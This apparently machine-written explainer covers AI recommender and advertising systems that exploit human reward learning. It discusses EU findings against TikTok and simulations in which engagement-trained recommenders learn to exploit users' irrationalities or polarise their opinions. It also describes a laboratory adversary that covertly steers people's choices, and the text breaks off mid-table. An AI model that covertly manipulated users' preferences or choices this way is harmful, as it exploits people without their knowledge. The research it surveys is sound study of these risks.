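# AI systems that target the brain's reward system to influence users for sellers, interest groups and states

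## The brain's reward system and the systems that choose what people see

Recommender systems, advertising systems and chatbots learn from how people respond to them. Recommender systems, which fill the feeds of TikTok and YouTube and suggest products on Amazon, predict how a user will respond to each available item and rank the items accordingly. Some of the responses that AI systems learn from, such as watching one more clip or coming back to check for likes, depend on brain circuits that deal with reward. The claim at issue is that someone can tune a system to those responses to get people to buy, believe or do what a seller, interest group or state wants.

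On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. By constantly "rewarding" users with new content, it wrote, some of these features fuel the urge to keep scrolling and shift the brain into "autopilot mode". A TikTok spokesperson called this depiction "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

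On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this time about how the feed ranks content. The Commission found that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content concerns sadness or body image. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. The Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight to users' stated preferences, Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Neither finding is final, and a final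 one could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

The TikTok case covers only part of the larger claim. It involves a commercial system, a learned ranking and a statement about the brain. But the evidence the Commission listed in February was TikTok's documents and data, a review of published research and interviews with experts. The Commission did not mention brain measurements of TikTok users. It also does not allege, in either finding, that TikTok steered anyone towards a particular purchase or opinion.

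### How the brain learns from reward

The standard account of reward learning starts from surprise. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and the learner corrects its expectation by some fraction of that error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. The rule simplifies the model of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Their full model also has terms for how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

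Suppose someone tries a new video app and expects nothing from it. The first three visits each turn up a clip worth 10 units of reward, and the fourth turns up nothing good. With α = 0.5:

| Visit | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Error (r − V) | New V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.375 |

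Each equally good clip raises the user's expectation by less than the one before, because the user has come to expect it. The fourth visit is dull, so the reward falls far short of what the user expected (a large negative prediction error), and the expectation drops by half.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described neurons in the midbrains of macaques that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and whose firing changed much like the value of the bracket in the formula. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more when the animal received an unexpected reward of juice, did not change their firing when the juice was fully expected, and fired less when expected juice failed to come. When a visual signal reliably came before the juice, the neurons fired at the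 signal and no longer at the juice. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes this shift as the signal taking on properties of the reward itself. By the same logic, the buzz of a phone could take on some of the appeal of the message it announces.

Recordings alone cannot show whether dopamine drives learning or merely accompanies it, but later experiments tested this in rats. Rats normally learn nothing about a cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because the reward then produces no prediction error. When researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons at the right moment, the rats learned about the redundant cue anyway. The error-like pattern is clearest in the neurons that run from the midbrain to the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that contains the nucleus accumbens and responds to expected and received rewards.

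Some findings do not fit the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa list dopamine neurons whose activity does not resemble a reward prediction error, and experiments in which dopamine supported learning without any reward. They expect the field either to improve the standard model substantially or to abandon it. They mention several rival proposals without choosing between them, including that dopamine signals how much an event stands out, that it helps animals infer what causes what, and that it carries prediction errors about more than reward. In tasks simple enough for the standard model to solve, dopamine signals mostly fit it. The model is therefore still a fair first approximation, but the evidence does not support treating dopamine as a simple measure of reward.

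### Rewards that come unpredictably

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines when a response earns a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, every tenth press of a lever might earn one. On a variable-ratio schedule, which slot machines use, the number of presses needed varies unpredictably around an average, such as ten.

Under the update rule, unpredictable rewards keep producing prediction errors. If every visit to the app gives a reward of 10 units, the error shrinks towards zero. If a random half of visits give 10 units and the rest give nothing, V eventually fluctuates around 5, so each rewarded visit produces an error of about +5 and each unrewarded one about −5, for as long as the user keeps coming. The rule does not show that the user will come back more often, since the expected reward is only half as large as on the app that rewards every visit.

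Animal studies provide some evidence about motivation. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that rats are more strongly attracted to a cue that precedes a reward half the time than to one that precedes it every time. The rats were responding to a cue and did not have to press a lever repeatedly to earn the reward, so the result is stronger evidence for a general pull from uncertainty than for the effect of any particular reward schedule.

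*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares feeds to slot machines because notifications arrive at irregular intervals and engaging clips appear unpredictably among dull ones. The comparison seems to describe the pattern accurately, but a variable schedule can arise without anyone having planned it. The maker of a slot machine sets the odds on purpose, whereas a feed may be irregular because its predictions are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and with a little over 5% on TikTok, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay on recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

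### Wanting and liking

Dopamine has a lot to do with reward, but popular accounts wrongly call it the brain's pleasure chemical. They also describe apps as giving it to users in doses. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* quotes a former president of Facebook, who spoke of giving users "a little dopamine hit" whenever someone liked or commented on a post.

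Robinson and Berridge separate two parts of reward: wanting, the drive to get something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. Berridge first believed that dopamine produced liking, but experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats showed the normal facial reactions of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, so they still liked sugar even though they had stopped wanting it.

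Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors can instead create strong new urges in up to 45% of patients who take them, and in some of these patients the urges turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave far more L-Dopa, another dopamine medicine, than their doctors prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

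The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls draws a less sharp line between wanting a reward and liking it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he holds that a single specification of a reward in the brain accounts for both the effort to obtain it and the emotion on receiving it. Even on that view, dopamine governs a learned attraction to cues, which is most of what matters for apps.

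A system that learns from behaviour gets a much better record of wanting than of liking. Someone who opens an app forty times a day and enjoys almost none of it can leave nearly the same log as someone who enjoys every visit. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, found that wanting, but not liking, predicted how often people checked their social networks and how problematic their use was. This correlation has several possible explanations, including that people who check often come to feel they want to.

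The evidence does not yet establish that social media works on the brain like a drug. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs and now, based on brain scans, extend it to some people with gambling and other behavioural addictions. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) did not find the signatures that researchers would expect from established addictions. Huys and Orben (2026) note this result in *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, an editorial in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Orben is also one of the study's senior authors.

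### How a recommender system ranks

None of this biology appears in the software. Narayanan describes a process that is much the same on all the large platforms.

1. The system gathers candidates. A fast, rough filter cuts the whole stock of posts or videos to a few hundred, because scoring everything would take far too long.
2. For each candidate, a learned model predicts engagement signals. An engagement signal is recorded behaviour, such as a click, a like or watch time, that the operator trains the system to predict or increase. The model in effect works out how similar users engaged with similar posts. It has plenty to go on: an hour a day on TikTok for four years yields records on more than half a million videos for a single user.
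3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per item. At Facebook, engineers set the weights by hand.
4. The system sorts the items by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one poster from filling the whole feed.

A company's aims shape its choice of signals and weights. YouTube ranked videos by expected clicks until 2012, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions". The score was a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a user would like, react to, comment on or reshare a post, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster.

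A single weight can greatly affect which posts people see, as two invented examples show. One is a recipe, which many people will like but few will comment on. The other is a provocative remark about cyclists.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Remark about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

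When a like and a comment each have a weight of 1, the recipe ranks first. If an engineer changes only the comment's weight, raising it above 2, the quarrel ranks first, even though the user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same. The Commission's demand about viewing time would amount to setting a weight of this kind to zero.

Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists. Narayanan argues that their expertise helps with the design of the interface, while the ranking algorithms are largely limited to finding patterns in what people do. If a pattern reflects a weakness for gossip or gambling-like suspense, the algorithm will use it without any representation of why it works.

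### Operators, sponsors and three forms of targeting

The operator is the company that runs a system. The sponsor is the seller, interest group or state whose aim the system serves, openly or not. Sometimes one party is both, as when a shop ranks its own goods.

The sponsor and the operator are often different parties, and the sponsor then has to work through whatever the operator's system rewards. Narayanan's example is the advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on a disgusting picture out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system treats it as a success and ignores everyone who left the page. Advertisers learned to exploit this, but their aims can also differ from the operator's. A seller wants purchases, and a feed that keeps people scrolling for another half hour may not increase sales.

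A system can use people's reward responses in three ways. Direct targeting tries to increase measured or predicted brain activity. An advertiser might, for example, run twenty cuts of a commercial through a brain-encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the video, sound, image or text a person sees or hears, and pick the cut with the highest predicted response in the ventral striatum. Model-based targeting steers a person using a learned model of how they respond to rewards. In the formula above, this means estimating the person's α from past choices and then deciding when to supply r. Targeting by proxy, which ordinary feeds do, increases engagement signals that partly reflect reward, without using a model of the brain.

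Brain-encoding models, laboratory programs that steer choices and feeds that hold attention can each fail at a different point, so evidence for one does not carry over to the others. A brain-encoding model may predict activity in the ventral striatum very well, yet raising that activity may not increase sales. A laboratory program may steer players who choose between two buttons for points when it controls every reward they get, but a shop has to compete with other influences on its customers, such as their friends and finances. A feed may hold people's attention for hours, but this does not establish which brain process is responsible, since people also scroll out of boredom or habit, or to follow election news. Nor does it establish that the feed worked for its sponsor, which takes separate evidence that people bought or believed something they otherwise would not have.

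Writers on the subject often switch from one form of the claim to another without noticing. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (2026) states that recommendations, likes, notifications and infinite scroll "all engage dopaminergic reward systems". That may be true, but food engages them too, so the statement doesn't distinguish a system that targets reward from anything else that people find rewarding.

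A more ambitious example is *Algorithmic dopamine economies* (Jose, Mathew and Arvind, 2026), a letter in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* from three members of a business school in Bengaluru. They use the phrase "algorithmic dopamine economy" for an environment in which feeds, recommendation engines and AI companions continually adjust what they offer in response to each user's clicks, pauses and scrolling speed. They propose that psychiatrists look for "algorithmic engagement dysregulation", with signs such as scattered attention, irritability after logging off and less enjoyment of life offline. They describe this as a way to think about exposure, not a new diagnosis.

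The letter contains no new data. It describes the link to the brain's reward-learning circuits as plausible but acknowledges that nobody has fully established a direct causal pathway. The scans and questionnaires it cites show associations, which could equally arise because people with certain reward responses use these products more. The letter describes targeting by proxy in detail, but the role of dopamine, which its title mentions, is a hypothesis about why that targeting works.

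Huys and Orben's argument is better supported because it starts from behaviour. They define a reward as an outcome that reinforces whatever came before it, and data from platforms suggest that likes reinforce posting in this way. Researchers can establish this without brain scans. They write that it is still largely unknown how such short-term reinforcement relates to long-term mental health.

### When influence counts as manipulation

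A system that has been shown to work through reward is not necessarily doing anything wrong, since good cooks and novelists also work through reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful account of where influence might become manipulation. It mainly covers systems that manipulate without any human intending it, but its four considerations apply equally when a sponsor does intend it.

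An AI system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its score in training. For example, a recommender that is scored on all future watch time has an incentive to change what users want if the new tastes are easier to satisfy. A change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's own choices is called a preference shift. A system may not act on this incentive because it may lack the data or the capacity. Its influence also depends on the time horizon, since no recommender can get someone addicted with a single video, but one that optimises over months can make many attempts.

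Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition distinguishes systematic patterns from accidents, and it doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Intent is hard to measure, and they found no consensus on how to do it.

Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is the main feature that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if they know about it but do not assent. Recommenders are hard to classify because most users know that an algorithm picks their videos, but very few know what it optimises. Carroll and colleagues do not settle how much a person must know for influence not to count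 as covert.

Harm is the most contested of the four. Testing whether a person would have been better off without the influence requires deciding what would have replaced it, which for a recommender could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Counting every change in a person as harm would be too broad, because a program that orders maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and they may have asked for it.

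Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four into a definition, but the four still allow a workable distinction between manipulation through rewards and a product that people simply enjoy. Heavy use alone does not separate the two. *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction* (2026) distinguishes frequent use that remains voluntary and flexible from use that persists despite known bad consequences and causes real distress or impairment. One better test is to ask people, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender take account of the answer. Someone who spends two hours a day on a feed, understands roughly how it works and would choose the same two hours again is enjoying a product rather than being manipulated.

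Suppose a running app takes money from a shoe company. A labelled advertisement in the app explaining why a new sole might help is persuasion. If a runner loves the app's badges and would keep them after reading exactly how they work, that is enjoyment, even though the badges may well produce prediction errors. Now suppose the app has learned that this runner buys things after breaking a streak of daily runs, and it quietly raises her targets in the week of a shoe sale so that the streak breaks. This case involves incentive, because the app earns a commission on each sale; intent, because it chose the targets by predicting their effect on her spending; and covertness, because she doesn't know it is doing this. Whether it also involves harm depends on whether she needed the shoes.

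## What theory and simulation predict about systems trained on engagement

An operator who trains a system to increase engagement does not specify how it should do so, so the system may learn to exploit users' weaknesses or change their preferences without being told to. In the early 2020s, several researchers built small simulations to find out when systems would learn such strategies, and these simulations remain the clearest demonstrations of the mechanism.

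### Immediate engagement and total engagement

A one-step recommender shows whichever item it predicts the user will engage with most right now. Let sₜ stand for what the system knows about the user at step t, a for an item it could show, and yₜ for the engagement that follows. The system picks the item a that maximises

E[yₜ | sₜ, a]

where E means the expected, or average, value. A feed that ranks posts by their predicted likes and comments works this way.

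A long-horizon recommender chooses its whole sequence of items to maximise total engagement over n steps:

E[y₁ + γy₂ + γ²y₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹yₙ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later engagement. At γ = 0 only the first term remains, and the system is a one-step recommender again. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions score best, usually aims to maximise such a total. Computer scientists call y the "reward", but it is the system's score, not an event in the user's brain.

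In an invented example, the two objectives favor different items. Engagement with item A stays the same at every step. Engagement with item B starts lower but doubles after three showings, because the user's taste has shifted.

| | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 6.0 |
| Item B | 0.40 each | 0.80 each | 6.8 |

The one-step system compares 0.60 with 0.40 and shows A at every step, so it never collects data on what happens after three showings of B. The long-horizon system shows B, which gets lower engagement for three steps but a higher total by the end. B's advantage depends on the horizon. The totals are equal at step six, at 3.6 each, so a system that counts only five steps shows A. A system that counts all ten steps also shows A if its γ is below about 0.84.

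The long-horizon system still has to find out about B. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the engagement that will follow from showing item a, and corrects it by a fraction of

y + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the user's situation afterwards, and "max" picks the best item to show next. The formula resembles a reward prediction error with an estimate of future engagement added, though only mathematically. Over many trials, the high engagement at step four raises the estimate for step three, then for step two, until B has the higher estimate at step one.

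*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem that a person may judge the same event differently after an AI system changes what they value. For example, someone who came to love betting through the system's influence might approve of that influence now, though they would have objected to it before. The paper argues that existing ways of aligning AI with human preferences may systematically reward questionable influence in this situation.

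### Simulated users with fixed weaknesses

A system can exploit people without changing them, and it doesn't need a long horizon to do so. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and k the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities, the chance that the user finishes it is

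exp(−d² − k²)

Gorman and Armstrong count only preferences towards the user's benefit, which they set at 10 − 100d². Zero is the benefit of whatever the user would have done instead.

Suppose a user has a 52% chance of finishing one video, with d² = 0.05 and k² = 0.60, and would gain 5 from it. The same user has a 78% chance of finishing another video, with d² = 0.15 and k² = 0.10, but would lose 5 from it. A system that maximises completed videos shows the second.

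Gorman and Armstrong compared four such systems, which differed in the information they started with, with a fifth that always showed the video the user would like best. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

| What the system knows at the start | Videos watched to the end | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | A loss |
| Preferences only | Between "nothing" and "both" | Smallest loss, but growing |
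| Irrationalities only | Same as preferences only | Large loss at first, then shrinking |
| Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Both, but shows what the user would like best | About 46% | About +3 |

The system given only the user's preferences recommended fairly suitable videos at first. It then inferred the user's irrationalities from which videos the user finished, and its choices got worse for the user as it got better at its task. Withholding psychological profiles from a recommender would therefore not have protected these users, because their viewing records contained enough information to infer their irrationalities.

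The size of the loss means little because Gorman and Armstrong chose to give irrationalities as much influence over viewing as preferences, and chose the threshold at which a video stops being worth the user's time. A lower threshold would turn some of the losses into gains. The more general result is that if people watch for two reasons and only one benefits them, a system that maximizes views will sacrifice that benefit whenever doing so increases views.

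Other theorists have described the same split as a conflict between impulse ("system 1") and deliberation ("system 2"). *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests that a platform seeking engagement might avoid interfaces that force a choice, because choosing can interrupt the impulsive mode, and might use previews to keep that mode active. Autoplay fits this description well. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user decides deliberately whether to engage, but impulse determines how long she stays. She then needs enough foresight to train the algorithm to serve her interests, for example by skipping a tempting clip today to get better recommendations next week.

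### Simulated users whose opinions can move

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. The paper's test compares the real system with one trained by the same process in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users prefer. If the two systems would make different recommendations in some situation, the real one exploits user tampering. The test does not require proof of intent, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because no platform has access to such a world.

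In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning program showed each of five users 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scored a point for each click. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Showing partisans an article from the opposing side raised their chance of later clicking their own side's articles, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and say they simplified it greatly.

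With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. By the second half they had become more partisan, and the program showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisans it had not encountered in training. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

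Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then kept recommending the one that had done best. This mostly harmless policy earned about as much engagement as the trained program. That weakens the commercial case for tampering, at least in this setting, because an operator could have avoided it with almost no loss of engagement. It also makes the result more worrying as an engineering problem, because the program learned the polarising strategy every time they retrained it, even though the strategy added little engagement.

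Polarisation was a side effect in that study, but it is the goal in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on an early version of the study. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 and +1. An article less than one unit from that belief pulls it closer, and an article further away pushes it away. Users who click more become easier to influence, and dissatisfied users leave.

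Sparr trained three versions of a recommender that differed only in which clicks earned points. The first earned a point for any click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and the third only for clicks on centrist or mildly partisan ones. These three, a hand-written baseline and a random recommender then each served the same 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations.

| Recommender | Share of articles clicked | Share of users who left |
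| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Any click counts | 60% | 15% |
| Only extreme articles count | 59% | 18% |
| Only moderate articles count | 51% | 23% |

The polarising version drove most beliefs to around −0.8 or +0.8. It typically started with mildly partisan articles, which drew clicks and so made users easier to influence, then moved on to extreme ones. The depolarising version brought most beliefs to between about −0.25 and +0.25.

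This simulation is the closest to the case of a sponsor with an agenda, and nobody wrote propaganda or told the program how to persuade. The polarising version lost only one percentage point of clicks and three percentage points of users compared with the version that counted any click. Sparr sees these losses as a strong argument against deploying such a system, but a state or campaign might gladly pay an operator to accept them. Sparr set the formulas behind these figures without real user data, so they can't be used to estimate how many clicks and users a real platform would lose by exerting the same influence.

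### Short horizons and repeated retraining

The main objection to this work on changing users is that the simulated users were changeable because their makers wrote rules for changing them. Many deployed systems also optimise only the next response, so their objective leaves out what a changed user will do later. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, describes traditional recommenders as one-step systems and says that reinforcement learning remains scarce at the scale of the web. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) likewise says it is common in the industry to show whatever has the highest predicted chance of brief engagement.

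Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, note that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, because their interests have changed or the unpredictable ones have left. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Training a learner only on its immediate results does not reward it for causing such a shift, but an outer process that repeatedly compares learners and keeps the best ones can favour those that happen to cause it.

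Krueger and colleagues first tested this in a game simple enough to make the result easy to interpret. On each turn, a program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A program trained to maximize only its current turn's score should defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many such programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained to maximize only its current turn's score. A program that had cooperated by chance was receiving the extra points when the programs were compared, so the process copied it.

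The same selection process had a similar effect on a simulated news site where each article shown made readers more interested in its topic. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. Only recommenders that were more than 60% accurate produced the extra change. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built shifting interests into the site, so the finding is that selection among one-step learners amplified the shift.

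YouTube now runs a process with much the same structure. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page already uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of a ranking. AI agents built on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to this model and to the definition of its reward. The agents train the variants, test the promising ones on live traffic and use the delayed business results to decide what to try next. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The process runs around 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers worked by hand. One agent wrote a reward function that added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a watch-page metric by 0.17%.

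This undercuts the claim that large deployed systems optimise only the next click. It does not show that YouTube changes what its users want, because Wang and colleagues report no measure of that. Their stated target is long-term satisfaction, for which they use survey responses, watch time and retention, and the agents must keep changes in certain other metrics within limits. The selection process also counts only effects that appear while a variant's experiment is running, so it misses any slower change in taste.

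A recommender with a longer horizon can still optimize over only a short period. Ben Ayed and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning recommender on a video platform and found that the number of videos users watched for over ten seconds rose by 15.81%. Sessions with at least ten interactions became 4.71% deeper. But the recommender's horizon was a single session, and it had trained in a simulator where each user's general interests stayed fixed. It could learn what order to show videos in, but not how to cultivate a new taste over several months.

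Other operators reward short-term signals of long-term use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are rare, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. Its method therefore identifies behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in use and rewards that behaviour. Netflix's ranker, described in *GenRec* (2026), uses estimates of how strongly a short-term response correlates with long-term outcomes, partly because this is easier to deploy than full reinforcement learning. In the invented example, the operator would notice that people who watch B tend to come back and add a bonus to B's score. With any bonus above 0.20, a one-step system shows B from the start.

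Spotify's version comes closest to being designed to change the user. *Impatient Bandits* describes a "stickiness" model that forecasts how strong a listening habit a user will form with, say, a podcast. Its designers assume that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by "fostering the formation of specific, recurring engagement patterns". Many listeners presumably welcome the habit, but an operator that forecasts habits and ranks by them is considering how its recommendations affect later behaviour. The objection depends on operators rarely doing this.

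### More realistic users

Some researchers now have language models play the users, so they don't need a formula for how tastes change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether recommendations would narrow over time. They built 5,000 simulated buyers of office products and 20,000 of toys from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, every buyer chose one recommended item, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices. Newer recommenders, which generate a code for the next item, generally kept a wider range than older ones, which score items from a list. Users' recommendations also converged more slowly with the newer recommenders.

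The type of recommender therefore matters, and the feedback loop narrows some people's choices faster than others'. But Yang and colleagues measured what users saw and did not look for deliberate steering. Their buyers also had to choose something in every round, so none could get bored and leave.

Language models may be the wrong stand-ins for people in these simulations. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs less than language models did, and that the two sets of changes correlated only weakly. A simulation with such users would probably exaggerate how much a recommender can change people. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checked its simulated users against real experiments with food recommendations, a much better test than plausibility, but acknowledges that the simulated users may miss abrupt shifts in preference. Researchers have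 mostly validated simulated users on ratings, clicks and purchases, and success on those measures is weak evidence that the users' tastes change realistically.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, started from real viewing records instead. In the economic theory they use, past consumption of an addictive good makes present consumption more rewarding. They fitted the equation

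p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where p is a score for how much the user likes the current video, C is the time spent on it (on a logarithmic scale) and T is the viewing already accumulated in the session. A positive w means that earlier viewing strengthens the appeal of the present video. They found a positive w among 10,000 volunteers on one short-video platform and 1,411 users of another, Kuaishou, with appeal peaking after about 6.7 and 4.9 minutes respectively. Records from a shopping site showed almost no such pattern. They then trained a language model to imitate the viewers.

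"Addiction" is a strong word for this result. The liking score p includes the share of the video that the user watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation. A pattern that peaks within seven minutes could also mean that people take a while to get absorbed and then tire, or that they stay longer in sessions where the videos happen to suit them. The equation makes simulated viewers more realistic than those in the early studies, but it does not show that a recommender created the desire to keep watching.

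A field experiment comes closer to testing the retraining loop on real people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users more short videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the intervention ended. The recommender had learned from the responses that many of these users liked celebrity videos, and it kept showing them more.

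Luo and colleagues think users already liked celebrity videos, and that the recommender had not detected this because it rarely showed them any. In their view, the campaign did not change anyone's taste. Engagement with item B may likewise double either because the user has changed or because the system has identified which version of B the user always liked. The platform's log could look identical in both cases. Telling them apart would require measuring what users want independently of what the feed shows them, both before and after.

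## Laboratory experiments in which an AI sets the rewards

The closest experimental test of model-based targeting is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). The researchers fitted a neural network to records of real people's choices, trained a second system to steer that network, and then tried the second system on new people. In the early simulations, by contrast, users changed according to rules that researchers had written.

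### Training on imitation people

In the simplest of the three tasks, a player chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen. Before each choice, a program assigns a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. The player then sees a smiley face, worth one cent, if the chosen square has a reward, and a sad face if it doesn't.

The work had three steps.

1. Dezfouli and colleagues built a "learner model" that imitates players. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one trial to the next, so its predictions depend on the whole history of choices and rewards. They fitted it to 484 people who had played the game for an earlier study, by minimising

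L = −Σ log π(aₜ)

where aₜ is the choice a person made on trial t and π(aₜ) is the probability the network had given to that choice. If the network gave it 80%, the trial adds 0.22 to L, and if it gave it only 20%, the trial adds 1.61.

2. They trained an "adversary" against the learner model. It scored a point whenever the learner model picked a target square, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The adversary used a form of Q-learning to choose among the four ways of placing the rewards on each trial. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with people.

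3. They recruited 157 new players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The learner model now made no choices. It only tracked each player's choices and rewards, and the adversary used its internal state to decide where to put the next reward.

The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not simply reward the target every time. The new players still chose the target on 70% of trials on average, when equal rewards might suggest 50%.

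The adversary had reached 76.4% against the learner model itself. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from the people whose choices trained the model. They also warn that the method has a general weakness, because an adversary can create reward sequences that seldom occur in ordinary play, leaving the learner model with little data for its predictions.

### How the adversary hid the rewards

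The adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. A made-up run of six trials shows how this works.

| Trial | Reward on target | Reward on other square | Player chooses | Player sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Target | Smiley face |
| 2 | Yes | No | Target | Smiley face |
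| 3 | No | Yes | Target | Sad face |
| 4 | No | No | Other | Sad face |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Target | Smiley face |
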